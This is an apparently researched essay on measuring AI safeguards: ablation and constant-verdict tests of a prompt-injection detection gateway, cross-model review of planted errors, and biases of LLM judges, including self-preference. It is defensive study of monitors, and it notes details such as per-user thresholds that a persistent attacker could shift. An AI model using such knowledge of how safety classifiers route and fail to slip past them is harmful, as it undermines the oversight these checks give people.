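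A second limit applies to improvements. Take a stub that answers "malicious" every time as the starting point. A real classifier can do better than the stub only by releasing benign inputs, and it does worse each time it releases an attack. If it releases $g$ benign inputs and $a$ attacks, its net gain over the stub is

$$g - a \le |R_{\text{benign}}|$$

where $R_{\text{benign}}$ contains the benign inputs in $R$. In the gateway this set was empty. The number of wrongly blocked benign inputs was 520 in the normal run and in both constant runs, so none of the 152 inputs that a verdict could release was benign. The best possible classifier for this position, on this benchmark, is therefore one that always answers "malicious". It would improve on the original by 12 decisions.

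An investigator who has only a log can still calculate a looser limit. If a share $p$ of the forwarded inputs is malicious, the other $(1-p)|B|$ are benign, and a classifier can gain at most that many decisions over the stub. Here $p$ was 96.82%, so the limit is 237 decisions. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş therefore want anyone who publishes an ablation of a routed stage to report what share of the inputs reaching it is malicious. Neither limit restricts how much harm a bad classifier could do by releasing attacks.

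### Why a better classifier did not help

The original classifier was broken throughout the recorded evaluation. A wrong setting in its tokenizer, the code that splits text into units for the model, scattered markers for unknown text between the words, which lengthened one input from 29 units to 51. As a result, the classifier had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.392 over the whole benchmark. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen malicious input higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

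Correcting the setting raised the AUC to 0.855, but the gateway's recall fell from 80.67% to 80.34%. The gateway caught 7 more attacks but let through 48 that it had previously caught. The number of benign prompts blocked by mistake stayed at 520.

A better classifier can lower recall here because it answers "benign" more often. The repaired classifier did so 2,747 times, compared with 1,342 before the repair. It recognized about 180 of the 237 benign inputs that reached it, up from about 13, but the gateway blocked them anyway. The gateway released only 53 of the 2,747 inputs that the classifier called benign, and all 53 were attacks.

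Even under a more generous release rule, the mix of inputs would have made it hard for a classifier to beat the stub. Among 1,000 inputs with the same mix, 968 are attacks and 32 are benign. The stub gets 968 right. A classifier that is correct 90% of the time on both kinds gets 900 right, and a system that followed its verdicts would release about 97 attacks along with 29 benign requests. If both kinds of error count equally, the classifier beats the stub only if it mislabels fewer attacks than the number of benign inputs it recognizes.

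A repaired classifier with an AUC of 0.855 might not be good enough, so Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also tried replacing the classifier with the larger version of PromptGuard 2, the Meta model whose effect in *LlamaFirewall* overlapped with that of AlignmentCheck. On the inputs that reached the stage, PromptGuard had an AUC of 0.916, against 0.368 for the original classifier. It correctly recognized 202 benign inputs, but the gateway released none of them. The replacement changed only 16 decisions, with 12 more attacks caught and 4 more missed.

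Putting the same model in the earlier stage that computes the risk score changed 1,015 decisions. Recall rose from 80.67% to 81.31%, and the share of benign prompts blocked fell from 4.16% to 3.69%. That stage determines which inputs go to arbitration and which the gateway handles without it, so a better score affects the outcome.

The shortage of benign inputs can't be the whole explanation. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also tested 3,003 prompts from public collections that weren't in the main benchmark. Among the ordinary benign inputs and attacks in this set, 323 reached the arbitration stage. Only 43.65% of those were malicious, so a good classifier had many benign requests to identify. PromptGuard recognized 114 of them, but the gateway's release rule alone was enough to keep all 114 blocked, so the transplant again changed nothing.

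That rule depends on scores from elsewhere in the gateway, so the bound of 152 applies to only one configuration. When PromptGuard was already computing the risk score, adding PromptGuard to the arbitration stage as well changed another 777 decisions, 724 of them for the worse. With the new scores, the release conditions were met 735 times, compared with never in the original gateway, so "benign" verdicts that used to be harmless now let attacks through.

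PromptGuard also added little in the arbitration stage when it had already done the earlier scoring. Its AUC was 0.413 on the inputs that still reached that stage. The first copy of a classifier filters out the inputs it can classify easily, so a second copy receives only the harder ones. This result is therefore an example of both overlapping safeguards and routing.

Even with the stronger model in both places, the gateway detected fewer attacks than the model alone. On the 3,003 prompts, the gateway caught 41.9% of the attacks and blocked 13.7% of the ordinary benign inputs, while PromptGuard alone caught 78.2% and blocked 16.9%. A builder who only tried better classifiers inside the arbitration stage might have concluded that they don't help, when the problem was the stage's position.

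### When deletion and substitution agree

Deleting a stage and replacing its verdicts with a fixed answer sometimes change the same decisions. Suppose a stage receives 1,000 inputs, half of them attacks, and judges 90% of each kind correctly. The system blocks every input the stage calls "malicious" and releases every input it calls "benign", so it stops 450 attacks and wrongly blocks 50 benign inputs. Deleting the stage and allowing its inputs changes those 500 decisions. Replacing every verdict with "benign" changes the same 500, because it also releases every input. The stage is still useful, since it gets 900 decisions right, while always answering "benign" or always answering "malicious" gets 500 right.

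In this example, deleting the stage and fixing its verdict at "benign" change the same decisions because of the release rule. The share of attacks among the inputs determines whether the classifier can outperform a fixed answer. If 968 of the 1,000 inputs were attacks, deletion and a constant "benign" verdict would still change the same decisions, but always answering "malicious" would now outperform the classifier. An investigator should therefore report what happens to an input after each verdict of a routed stage and how many of the forwarded inputs are actually malicious.

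If every safeguard reads every input and any one of them can block it, switching off a check has the same effect as making it always answer "benign", so ordinary deletion gives a sound answer. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş tested one such system, LLM Guard, whose separate checks don't route inputs to one another. On the 3,003 prompts, the full set caught 57.9% of attacks, and without its injection classifier it caught 26.6%. The classifier's leave-one-out effect is therefore 31.3 percentage points, close to the 32.6% it caught alone.

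One step in BARBICAN can sensibly be tested by deletion. After the policy stage allows a request, the gateway can still block it because of warning signs from earlier stages. No design document mentions this step. Switching it off lost 1,146 detections, more than deleting the arbitration stage did, and removed 75 false positives.

The step considered 15,605 requests, of which 22.75% were malicious, and blocked 1,221, of which 93.86% were malicious. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş calculated that blocking 1,221 of the same requests at random would catch about 278 attacks instead of 1,146. Always blocking would catch nearly every attack but also stop every benign prompt. No simple substitute performs nearly as well as the step, so in this case the loss after deletion reflects the step's ability to distinguish malicious requests from benign ones.

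### A fixed answer as a routine check

The broken tokenizer had gone unnoticed because the classifier's verdicts hardly affected the gateway's accuracy, precision and recall, which looked normal. A constant run would have revealed this immediately. It would also have shown how much the stage slowed requests, since always answering "malicious" reduced the average time per request from 89.8 to 34.5 milliseconds while catching 12 more attacks.

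An unplanned test gave the same result. On a second computer with a different type of processor, small numerical differences reversed 166 of the classifier's verdicts, but only 2 of the 25,000 final decisions changed.

Software testers have used fixed answers in this way for years. *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods* (Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues, 2018) examined more than 28,000 methods in 21 Java projects. A method is a named block of code that other code can call. The researchers' tool emptied one method at a time or made it return a fixed value, then ran the project's tests. If every test still passed, the tests weren't checking anything the method did. All 21 projects had methods whose behavior no test checked.

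*Extreme mutation testing in practice* (2021) describes trying both fixed answers for a method that returns true or false. If the tests pass with both, they don't check the method at all, and if they pass with only one, they check it partially. The arbitration stage resembles the second case, since recall rose by only 0.10 percentage points when the stage always answered "malicious" but fell by 1.12 points when it always answered "benign".

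A team could easily automate this check by running both constants before each release and raising an alarm if the results barely differ. A person would still need to interpret the alarm. Vera-Pérez and colleagues went through 101 untested methods with the developers, who thought only 30 were worth testing further. Similarly, if a safeguard's verdicts have no effect on a benchmark, the safeguard may be useless, or the benchmark may lack the cases the safeguard was built for.

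The check would also miss many faults because it measures a stage's influence, not whether its verdicts are right. In BARBICAN, the two constants produced results 152 detections apart before the tokenizer repair and 151 apart after. (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş trace the difference of one to a small inconsistency in another component.) An alarm based on this range would have sounded both times, so it couldn't have revealed that the classifier was broken. If a stage has a lot of influence but makes bad decisions, the alarm might never sound.

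Finding the tokenizer fault required a different test, which compared the tokenizer's output with that of the version used in training. After the repair, the two outputs matched on all 20 sample texts. Such a test takes little enough compute to run automatically once someone has thought of it.

Neither test would detect a contaminated benchmark. At one point the gateway's memory of known attacks contained 413 entries copied from the evaluation prompts, and recall in an intermediate test was 86.89%, which looked like an improvement. The team discovered the copying only when someone checked the memory for overlap with the benchmark, and removed the entries before the evaluation discussed here.

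### How far the gateway's figures carry

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş evaluated their own system and chose which changes to test. Their findings are unflattering to the system, so bias in its favor is less of a concern, but the findings do support the paper's argument about method. They say they reported every run, and they have released a record of each decision that lets readers recompute most of the results. Readers can't yet run the gateway, because the source code and benchmark texts belong to an unfinished graduate thesis.

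The benchmark is a larger problem. The project's own generator wrote 20,519 of the 25,000 prompts, and a simple model could label 96.7% of the whole set correctly from the first word of each prompt. Four of the five hand-written gateway rules that send inputs to review respond only to the synthetic prompts, because they look for formatting that the generator produces. That match may partly explain the high concentration of attacks at the arbitration stage. The 43.65% share in the separate test suggests that the stage could receive a very different mix in real use.

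Some of the public prompts also have doubtful labels. The benchmark includes 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of plain requests and requests phrased as jailbreaks. The import script labeled every plain request benign and every jailbreak-style request malicious, but 495 of the 1,000 plain requests were harmful and 468 of the 1,000 jailbreak-style requests were harmless. These errors affect the gateway's accuracy and recall scores. The claim that all 152 changed decisions involved attacks also depends on the labels, though the count itself does not.

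The bound also assumes that the gateway's verdict on one prompt can't affect what happens to the next. The gateway can violate this assumption, because it lowers two of its thresholds by 0.10 for a user if it has refused more than 62.5% of that user's requests so far. The benchmark sends every prompt as the same user, whose share of refused requests ended near 42% in the normal run, so the rule stayed inactive. Changing the order of the prompts didn't change any decisions either. The assumption therefore seems safe for these runs.

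The bound failed in another test. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş had calculated from the log what would happen if the late enforcement step blocked every request it considered. When they made the change in the live gateway, the simulated user passed the 62.5% limit during the warm-up, and the thresholds stayed lower for all 25,000 prompts. The number of inputs reaching the arbitration stage doubled to 14,944, and the malicious share among them fell to 71.09%. In ordinary use, a persistent attacker could pass the same limit, and each verdict on their requests might then affect how the gateway treats the next one. To get a bound that holds under those conditions, an investigator would have to treat each user's whole sequence of requests as one input.

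The only other routed system they measured is also their own, an earlier gateway for the same protocol described in *CASCADE* (Abasıkeleş Turgut and Gümüş, 2026). In that gateway, a general-purpose LLM, Llama 3, reviewed some of the uncertain requests. Of the 1,628 requests it reviewed, 92.94% were malicious. Always answering "malicious" would have changed 136 decisions. Llama 3 was right in 66 of these and the fixed answer in 70, so the model's judgment did not improve accuracy. If requests held for human review count as caught, the model changed no decisions. It did turn 1,492 held requests into blocks, which would have left much less for a human to review.

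Two gateways from one group can't show how common this pattern is. Their similarity may come from shared design habits, since both forward mostly malicious traffic to a model whose "benign" verdicts can release little or none of it. But the derivation of the bound applies to any routed stage where one verdict always blocks. A team can find $|R|$ for such a stage by running it with every verdict set to "benign" and counting the forwarded inputs that get through.

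## What review by a different model catches

Replacing a stage's verdicts with a fixed answer shows how much those verdicts influence the outcome, but not whether they are right. To test whether they are right, an investigator can give the reviewer outputs that contain known errors, then count the errors it finds and the false alarms it raises. Researchers have used this approach to compare several ways of having an LLM review written work. In self-review, a model checks its output in the conversation that produced it. In fresh-session review, the same model checks the output in a new session, without that conversation. Cross-model review uses a different model, usually from another developer.

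### Why "another model" is not a single change

Suppose the company with the email pipeline has been asking its generator to recheck each draft in the same conversation. It now sends the drafts to another developer's model, which catches more errors. At least four differences could explain the improvement:

- The new reviewer doesn't see the conversation, so the generator's earlier reasoning can't influence it.
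- It may have different information, such as the company's documents or a fuller description of the task.
- It may be a more capable model, which would find more errors in anyone's drafts.
- Its developer trained it differently, so it may notice errors that the generator both makes and overlooks.

The company doesn't need another developer's model to open a new session, change the prompt or upgrade to a better model. Only the difference in training supports the usual argument for cross-model review, which is that different models miss different errors.

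Changing only the information a reviewer receives can greatly change what it flags. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra review scientific programs that each carried out one step of a larger problem. When the task description opened with the whole problem, the model flagged 87.7% of the defective programs and 68.7% of the correct ones in at least one of eight readings. It faulted some correct programs for not solving the whole problem. After Dong rewrote the description to focus on the step, the figures for the same programs fell to 72.8% and 36.0%.

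*Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests the effects of changing the model and the data source separately. In its simulation, agents proposed actions such as changing a database, sometimes based on outdated records, and an action went ahead only if two verifier calls both approved it. When both calls used the same small model and the same data source, they approved 74.2% of unsafe actions. Using a different model for the second call reduced this to 62.9%, using an independent data source reduced it to 33.3%, and making both changes reduced it to 22.9%.

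Even the 11-point gain from a different model may have little to do with training. On the shared source, the second model alone approved 63.6% of unsafe actions, so pairing it with the first made almost no difference. It was a stricter reviewer than the first model and also rejected more safe actions (31.4% compared with 12.1%). The benefit of an independent source was much larger, but Zheng and colleagues did not find it in a similar test with financial documents.

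### One set of planted errors, ten kinds of review

Two preprints by a single researcher test fresh-session and cross-model review on the same material. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. According to the researcher's logs, the same model then planted five errors in each: a factual error, a contradiction, a problem that would arise in real use, something a reader could misunderstand and an omission. One planted error made a function for counting business days include Saturdays.

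*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared four ways for Claude to review these artifacts. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) added GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, each reviewing with and without the request that had produced the artifact. Each of the ten conditions covered all 30 artifacts three times, for 900 sessions. A program matched the reviewers' findings to the 150 planted errors.

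The table gives precision ($P$), recall ($R$) and F1, which combines them as $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$ and is high only when both are high. Song computed each score per review and then averaged, so applying the formula to the average precision and recall doesn't exactly reproduce the average F1.

| Reviewer | What it saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
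| Claude Opus 4.6, second pass | Whole conversation and first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, new session | Request and artifact | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fresh session | Artifact only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Request and artifact | 35.1% | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Artifact only | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Request and artifact | 30.6% | 24.9% | 26.8% |
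| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Artifact only | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Request and artifact | 28.6% | 38.4% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Artifact only | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |

After correction for nine comparisons, only the second pass in the same conversation differed significantly in F1 from the fresh-session review, and it scored lower. GPT-5.4 had the highest F1 because it found more errors, not because its findings were more reliable. GPT-5.4's artifact-only condition comes closest to isolating the effect of changing the model, because it used the same prompt as Claude's fresh session. The 3.5-point difference in F1 between those two could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, also an outside model, found fewer of the errors than a fresh session of Claude.

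Withholding the request raised F1 by 3.0 points for Flash and 2.2 for Pro, and lowered it by 0.2 for GPT-5.4. Song did not test these differences for significance. The table also leaves out 14 failed sessions. If each is counted as a review that found nothing, F1 rises by 0.9 points for Flash, 2.2 for Pro and 0.9 for GPT-5.4.

### The run that changed the fresh-session result

The first version of *Cross-Context Review* reported that a fresh session beat all three other ways of using Claude. That conclusion came from statistical tests on the first of three runs, and the other runs look different:

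| F1 for Claude's reviews | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, artifact only | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% |
| Same conversation | 25.7% | 28.6% | 19.4% (later excluded) |
| New session with the request | 23.8% | 20.8% | 26.9% |
| Second pass in the same conversation | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% |

While reusing the records for the cross-model study, Song found that 92% of the descriptions of findings in the third self-review run were already in the script that wrote its result files, word for word. Song excluded the run because the descriptions might not be the model's unedited output. This raised the average F1 for self-review from 24.5% to 27.1%, compared with 28.6% for a fresh session, and the p-value for the difference rose from .043 to .26.

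Just 30 doubtful reviews out of 360 had been enough to make a fresh session look better than ordinary self-review. Song published the correction although it removed one of the paper's main claims. A fresh session still beat a second pass in the same conversation (p = .004 on the averages), although the two were level in the third run. Language may explain some of that difference, because the fresh sessions tended to answer in English and the second passes in Korean. A team that wants Claude to review a draft twice has some reason to open a new session for the second review, but these data don't show that a new session is better for a single review.

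### Comparing pairs of reviews

Two reviews usually find more errors than one, so a cross-model review should be compared with a second review by the original model. Song made this comparison using reviewers that saw only the artifact. In the first run, a fresh session of Claude found 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85 (56.7%). Two fresh sessions of Claude together found 64 (42.7%). The difference is 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 6.7 to 22.0 points (p = .006 after correction for three comparisons). Other combinations of runs gave lower totals, but even the worst mixed pair (44.7%) found more than the best Claude pair.

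GPT-5.4 found 64 errors in a single review, as many as the two Claude reviews together, so the mixed pair may have done better only because it included a stronger reviewer. To check, Song compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews on the 29 artifacts for which no session had failed. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the GPT-5.4 pair found 76. The difference is 4.1 percentage points, with an interval from −2.1 to 10.3, so it could be due to chance. Roughly 10 points of the mixed pair's original 14-point lead over the Claude pair come from replacing both Claude reviews with GPT-5.4, and only about 4 come from mixing the models.

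Separating the effect of training from that of ability would require an outside reviewer about as good as Claude. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a natural candidate, since its recall was 29.3% against Claude's 27.1%, but Song does not report how many errors the two find together. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer after Claude and GPT-5.4 raised the total only from 85 errors to 87.

The results for different types of artifact are harder to explain by the reviewers' ability. On tutorials, all six cross-model conditions (F1 of 30.1% to 42.1%) scored higher than all four Claude conditions (17.4% to 24.5%), even though one of the six used Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest outside reviewer overall. On code, the fresh session of Claude scored 40.7%, and the highest score from an outside model was GPT-5.4's 37.2%. Song reports these figures descriptively and did not test them, and the way the study scored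 and recorded reviews could also have affected them.

### What the scoring could distort

Nobody checked the matching program's results by hand. The program credits a reviewer with finding an error if a finding gives the same line number, even if it describes a different problem. It also looks for words from the Korean description of the error. In the first run, 20 of the 30 fresh-session reviews by Claude were in English, while most of the other reviews were in Korean, so the program may have missed some of Claude's correct findings. That would lower a Claude pair's score more than a mixed pair's.

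The Claude records are also weaker evidence than the others, because another Claude session copied the results into files and the original output no longer exists. For GPT-5.4, the original output survives, but the model ran in a tool that could read files in its working directory, and Song has no record of which directory that was. None of GPT-5.4's findings mentions the answer files, which is reassuring but doesn't prove it had no access to them.

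A more basic limitation is that Claude planted the errors deliberately. The case for cross-model review is that a model may overlook the kinds of mistakes it tends to make, but the errors it inserts on request may not be of those kinds. The experiment therefore measures how well reviewers find plausible errors in general, and provides little evidence about blind spots that a producer shares with a reviewer using the same model.

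### Overlap and unique catches

Jaccard overlap is a common measure of how similar two reviewers' findings are. It is the number of errors that both found, divided by the number of distinct errors that either found:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{35}{85} = 41.2\%$$

for the first-run reviews by Claude and GPT-5.4. On its own, the figure is hard to interpret. Two fresh sessions of Claude overlapped by 52.2% on average, so changing the model did reduce the overlap. But if Claude and GPT-5.4 had found 56 and 64 of the 150 errors independently of each other, they would have shared only about 24, for an overlap of 25%. They agreed more often than that, presumably because some errors are easier for any model to find.

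Two reviewers' findings can have low overlap even when the second reviewer adds nothing. If the first finds 40 errors and the second finds 10, all among those 40, the overlap is 25%.

Unique catches, the errors that only one reviewer finds, are more useful for judging a safeguard. If someone corrects every error that either reviewer reports, a reviewer's unique catches equal its leave-one-out effect. The first-run figures give these contributions:

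| Planted errors found | Alone | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64 | 29 | 46.5 |
| Claude, fresh session | 56 | 21 | 38.5 |
| Sum | 120 | 50 | 85 |

Some of GPT-5.4's 29 unique catches may come from having a second review, which another Claude session would also have provided. The first Claude session caught 56 errors, and a second fresh session caught 8 more. Using GPT-5.4 instead of Claude for the second review therefore caught 21 more errors.

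Such a baseline needs enough data to be useful. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) tested a code-review pipeline three times on each of eight cases, with one planted defect per case. Two versions of the pipeline used the same first-round prompts, but one found the defect in 15 of 24 runs and the other in 20. That difference of 5 detections was larger than the second round's contribution, which was 3 in one version and 2 in the other. One two-round version also appeared to improve significantly on a single round (22 of 24 runs against 14, p = .017), but the p-value rose to .0625 when the three runs of each case were treated as related.

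A unique catch also has no effect unless the pipeline acts on it. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) examined reviews of code patches by Claude 5.5 models. Among reviews that passed a patch, 163 named a specific functional concern, 21 only hedged and 106 raised no concern. Counting every concern in the text will credit such a reviewer with more catches than counting only rejected patches.

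Models can also complement checks that don't use a model. In another of Dong's studies, 140 data tables contained planted faults. Software rules written from the tables' documentation caught 92, GPT-5.6 Terra caught 65, and together they caught 112. Only the model caught 20 of these, mostly tables with mixed units or swapped columns. It caught none of the tables with duplicated rows or a shuffled column, faults that require comparing many rows to detect. A builder deciding what to pair with a reviewer learns more from the kinds of error it misses than from a single overlap figure.

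### Which false alarms are false

Cross-model review also produces findings that match no planted error, and someone has to read them. The 526 successful cross-model sessions in Song's study produced 1,995 of these, or about 3.8 per review. GPT-5.4 produced roughly five per artifact-only review, based on its precision and recall. It also caught about one error per artifact that the Claude review had missed, so a reader would have to go through about five unmatched findings for each additional error caught. The reviewers' severity ratings don't help much with the sorting, because the outside models rated 54.7% of their unmatched findings as major or critical.

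Some of these are real false alarms. Song's keyword search suggests that 136 of them wrongly claimed that features or tools associated with Claude did not exist, which may reflect gaps in the reviewers' training data. But the artifacts may also contain defects that nobody planted, and the scoring counts correct reports of these as false alarms.

In ordinary software, such defects can be very common. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models to look for bugs in 20 software projects and compared their findings with 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. At most 8.1% of a model's findings in any test matched that list, but a panel of four of the models judged 84% of a sample of the unmatched findings to be real bugs. Models often share errors, so their agreement alone would be weak evidence. However, a human graded 180 findings without seeing the panel's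 verdicts and, excluding findings that either considered inconclusive, agreed with the panel on 93%.

Dong had the same problem in a study of scientific results. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 12 of 74 reports that were meant to be correct, but 8 of the 12 flags identified mistakes Dong had made in building the reports. Investigators should therefore read at least a sample of the unmatched findings before using them to calculate a false-alarm rate.

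### Evidence from errors that models made themselves

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested the blind-spot argument more directly, using mistakes models had made while solving problems. They had 37 openly available models check answers to questions in logic, mathematics and other subjects. They measured the benefit as verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly and 75% of the answers a verifier accepts are correct, the gain is 15 points. Gains were largest when the verifier came from a different family of models and smallest when a model checked itself. Among pairs from different families, the gain shrank as the two models' solutions became more similar, as expected if shared habits of reasoning create shared blind spots.

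Model ability also complicates these results. A strong model that checks its own answers has few mistakes to find, and those may be hard to detect. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all detected errors more easily in Claude's mathematics than in the work of the two stronger models. Some of the advantage of checking other families' work may therefore come from checking weaker models. Lu and colleagues suggest that the gains from self-checking may also be small because newer models already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the answers from one recent family and in 1% to 2% of those from two older ones.

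No independent study appears to have repeated Song's comparison of pairs. Song tried the comparison on published data from an older benchmark with 649 flawed answers by GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B. One review by the model that wrote the answer plus one by Claude 3 Opus caught 0.5 percentage points more of the flawed answers than two reviews by the model that wrote them (interval −1.2 to 2.2). Mixing models caught more of GPT-4's flawed answers but fewer of Llama's, and false alarms rose and fell with the catches. This is weak evidence either way, because the data came from early 2024 and the reviewers only had to say whether an answer contained an error.

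Developers have since replaced all three outside models in Song's study. Dong tested newer models on short programs by Claude Haiku 4.5. Of these programs, 110 had passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and 150 had passed both. Each reviewer read each program eight times and flagged it if any reading produced a blocking objection. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 33 of the 110 defective programs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 4. Terra caught 32 that Sonnet missed, and Sonnet caught 3 that Terra missed, which looks like strong support for using another developer's model.

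But Terra also flagged 16.0% of the correct programs and Sonnet only 3.3%, so Sonnet may have had a higher threshold for blocking. When Dong counted every objection, not only the blocking ones, Sonnet objected to more programs than Terra did, 59.1% against 34.5% of the defective ones and 34.0% against 19.3% of the correct ones. Dong's software also ran Sonnet at temperature zero, so its eight readings were nearly identical, while Terra's varied and had more chances to catch something new. With one reading each, the gap in recall fell from 26.4 points to 10.1.

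With four readings each, GPT-6 Astra caught 11.5 percentage points more of the defective programs than Terra, a model from the same developer, at about the same false-alarm rate. This exploratory comparison suggests that upgrading to a better model from the same developer can also catch considerably more defects. None of the comparisons between developers held the false-alarm rate equal, so they don't show whether Terra's extra catches came from different training or from a lower threshold for blocking. Dong built the auditing system, and Astra reviewed the reports on these studies, including those that measured Astra.

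## When models score the ablation

In the studies of cross-model review, researchers could check the results because they had planted the errors or could run tests. Most ablations have no such check, and a study can produce thousands of outputs, so the outputs are often scored by an LLM, called a judge. The judge's mistakes then become part of the safeguard's estimated effect.

### How a judge's errors enter the estimate

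A judge's sensitivity, $Se$, is its recall (the share of bad outputs it flags), and its specificity, $Sp$, is the share of good outputs it passes. If a share $p$ of the outputs is bad, the judge flags a share

$$q = Se\,p + (1-Sp)(1-p)$$

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) shows that if the scoring model's sensitivity ($Se$) and specificity ($Sp$) are the same in both arms of a comparison, the observed difference is the true difference multiplied by $Se + Sp - 1$. This factor is the share of bad outputs the model catches minus the share of good outputs it flags by mistake.

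Suppose that 20% of the email pipeline's replies are bad without a safeguard and 10% are bad with it, and that the judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. Without the safeguard, the judge flags 24% of replies (16% correctly and 8% as false alarms). With the safeguard, it flags 17% (8% correctly and 9% as false alarms). The judge's flags therefore show an improvement, but of only 7 points instead of the true 10, because the difference is multiplied by 0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7. The proportional reduction shrinks even more, from 50% to 29%, because the judge's precision falls when fewer replies are bad.

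The result can be much worse if the judge's accuracy differs between the arms. In this table, the true rates are always 20% and 10%, and the specificity is always 0.9:

| Sensitivity without and with the safeguard | Flagged without | Flagged with | Apparent reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 24% | 17% | 7 points |
| 0.5 and 0.9 | 18% | 18% | none |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 26% | 14% | 12 points |

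In the middle row, the safeguard halves the number of bad replies, but the scores show no effect. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) explains how this can happen. Each arm's reading is off by its false alarms minus its misses, and the estimated effect is off by the difference between the two arms' errors. Without the safeguard, the judge raises false alarms on 8% of all replies and misses bad replies amounting to 10% of all replies, so its reading is 2 points too low. With the safeguard, the figures are 9% and 1%, so its reading is 8 points too high. The two errors differ by 10 points, which cancels the safeguard's entire 10-point effect.

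If a judge is more accurate on one version of a system than on another, scoring more outputs only makes the wrong estimate more precise. When the true effect is small, a slight difference in the judge's accuracy can reverse the direction of the measured effect. In an example from Schultzberg, a change to a product raises the share of good answers from 63% to 65%. The judge recognizes 90% of the good answers from the old version and 87% of those from the new one, and is equally accurate on bad answers from both. As a result, the measured share of good answers falls by 0.25 points.

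### How a safeguard can change the judge's accuracy

Safeguards often change other features of an output besides whether it is bad, and those changes can affect how many errors the judge catches. If a verifier makes the generator cite the company's documents, the judge has more to check claims against and may catch more of the remaining errors. The safeguard would then look less effective than it is. A safeguard that adds warnings makes replies longer, which may make errors harder to spot. Another might soften the wording of bad replies without correcting anything. Suppose 20% of replies are bad with or without this safeguard, and the judge wrongly flags 10% of good replies in both arms. If it catches 80% of the bad replies without the safeguard but only 50% of the softened ones, it will report that the safeguard cut bad replies from 24% to 18%, even though the true rate didn't change.

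The judge may also receive less evidence in one arm, as happened with the incomplete packets in Moutesidis's pilot. Dong had a similar problem comparing defective programs that model auditors had missed with ones they had caught. A model rated whether each program's specification settled how the program should behave. In the first rating sheet, 42 of the 53 entries for caught programs lacked the inputs on which the program failed, and the model answered "cannot tell" for all 42. The share rated as unsettled was 54.2 percentage points higher for the missed programs. After Dong supplied the inputs and reran the rating, the gap was 19.8 points. Some of that change could come from the rerun itself, but the missing inputs had favored Dong's hypothesis.

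Crayton measured how a scorer's errors varied between conditions in an experiment on made-up facts. Six models answered questions about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, under prompts that applied different kinds of pressure. An automatic scorer, which used fixed rules and passed ambiguous cases to an LLM, decided whether each response made an unsupported claim. In a balanced sample of 288 responses, the scorer agreed with a reference rater, the model Mistral Large 3, on 92.4%. But it wrongly flagged 1 of 38 acceptable responses under one prompt and 7 of 21 under another.

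Those counts are too small to establish that the rates differ (p = .11), so Crayton also had the reference rater score the same 300 cases under several prompts. In the automatic scorer's ratings, telling a model that it surely knew the answer produced a rate of unsupported claims 9.3 points higher than neutrally asking it to reconsider. In Mistral's ratings, the difference was 2.3 points (interval −3.2 to 7.8), and a second model rater's scores also gave 2.3. Two other comparisons kept their direction. Nobody checked the reference raters against human judgments, so the 2.3-point estimate may also be wrong.

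A judge's accuracy can also depend on which model wrote the text. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Gemma 4 31B judged answers to biology questions by two smaller models. Its value of $Se + Sp - 1$, where 0 is no better than guessing, was 0.53 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.18 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. Mistral Large showed much the same gap (0.38 and 0.09), which suggests that the gap isn't explained by Gemma 4 being lenient toward its own model family. The gap was far smaller on math questions. This problem could arise in an ablation of a safeguard that has a second model rewrite the generator's drafts, because the judge would be comparing text written by different models.

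### Self-preference

Judges may also favor text they wrote. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 2 all preferred their own summaries to those written by other models and people. The preference was stronger when a model was better at recognizing its own text.

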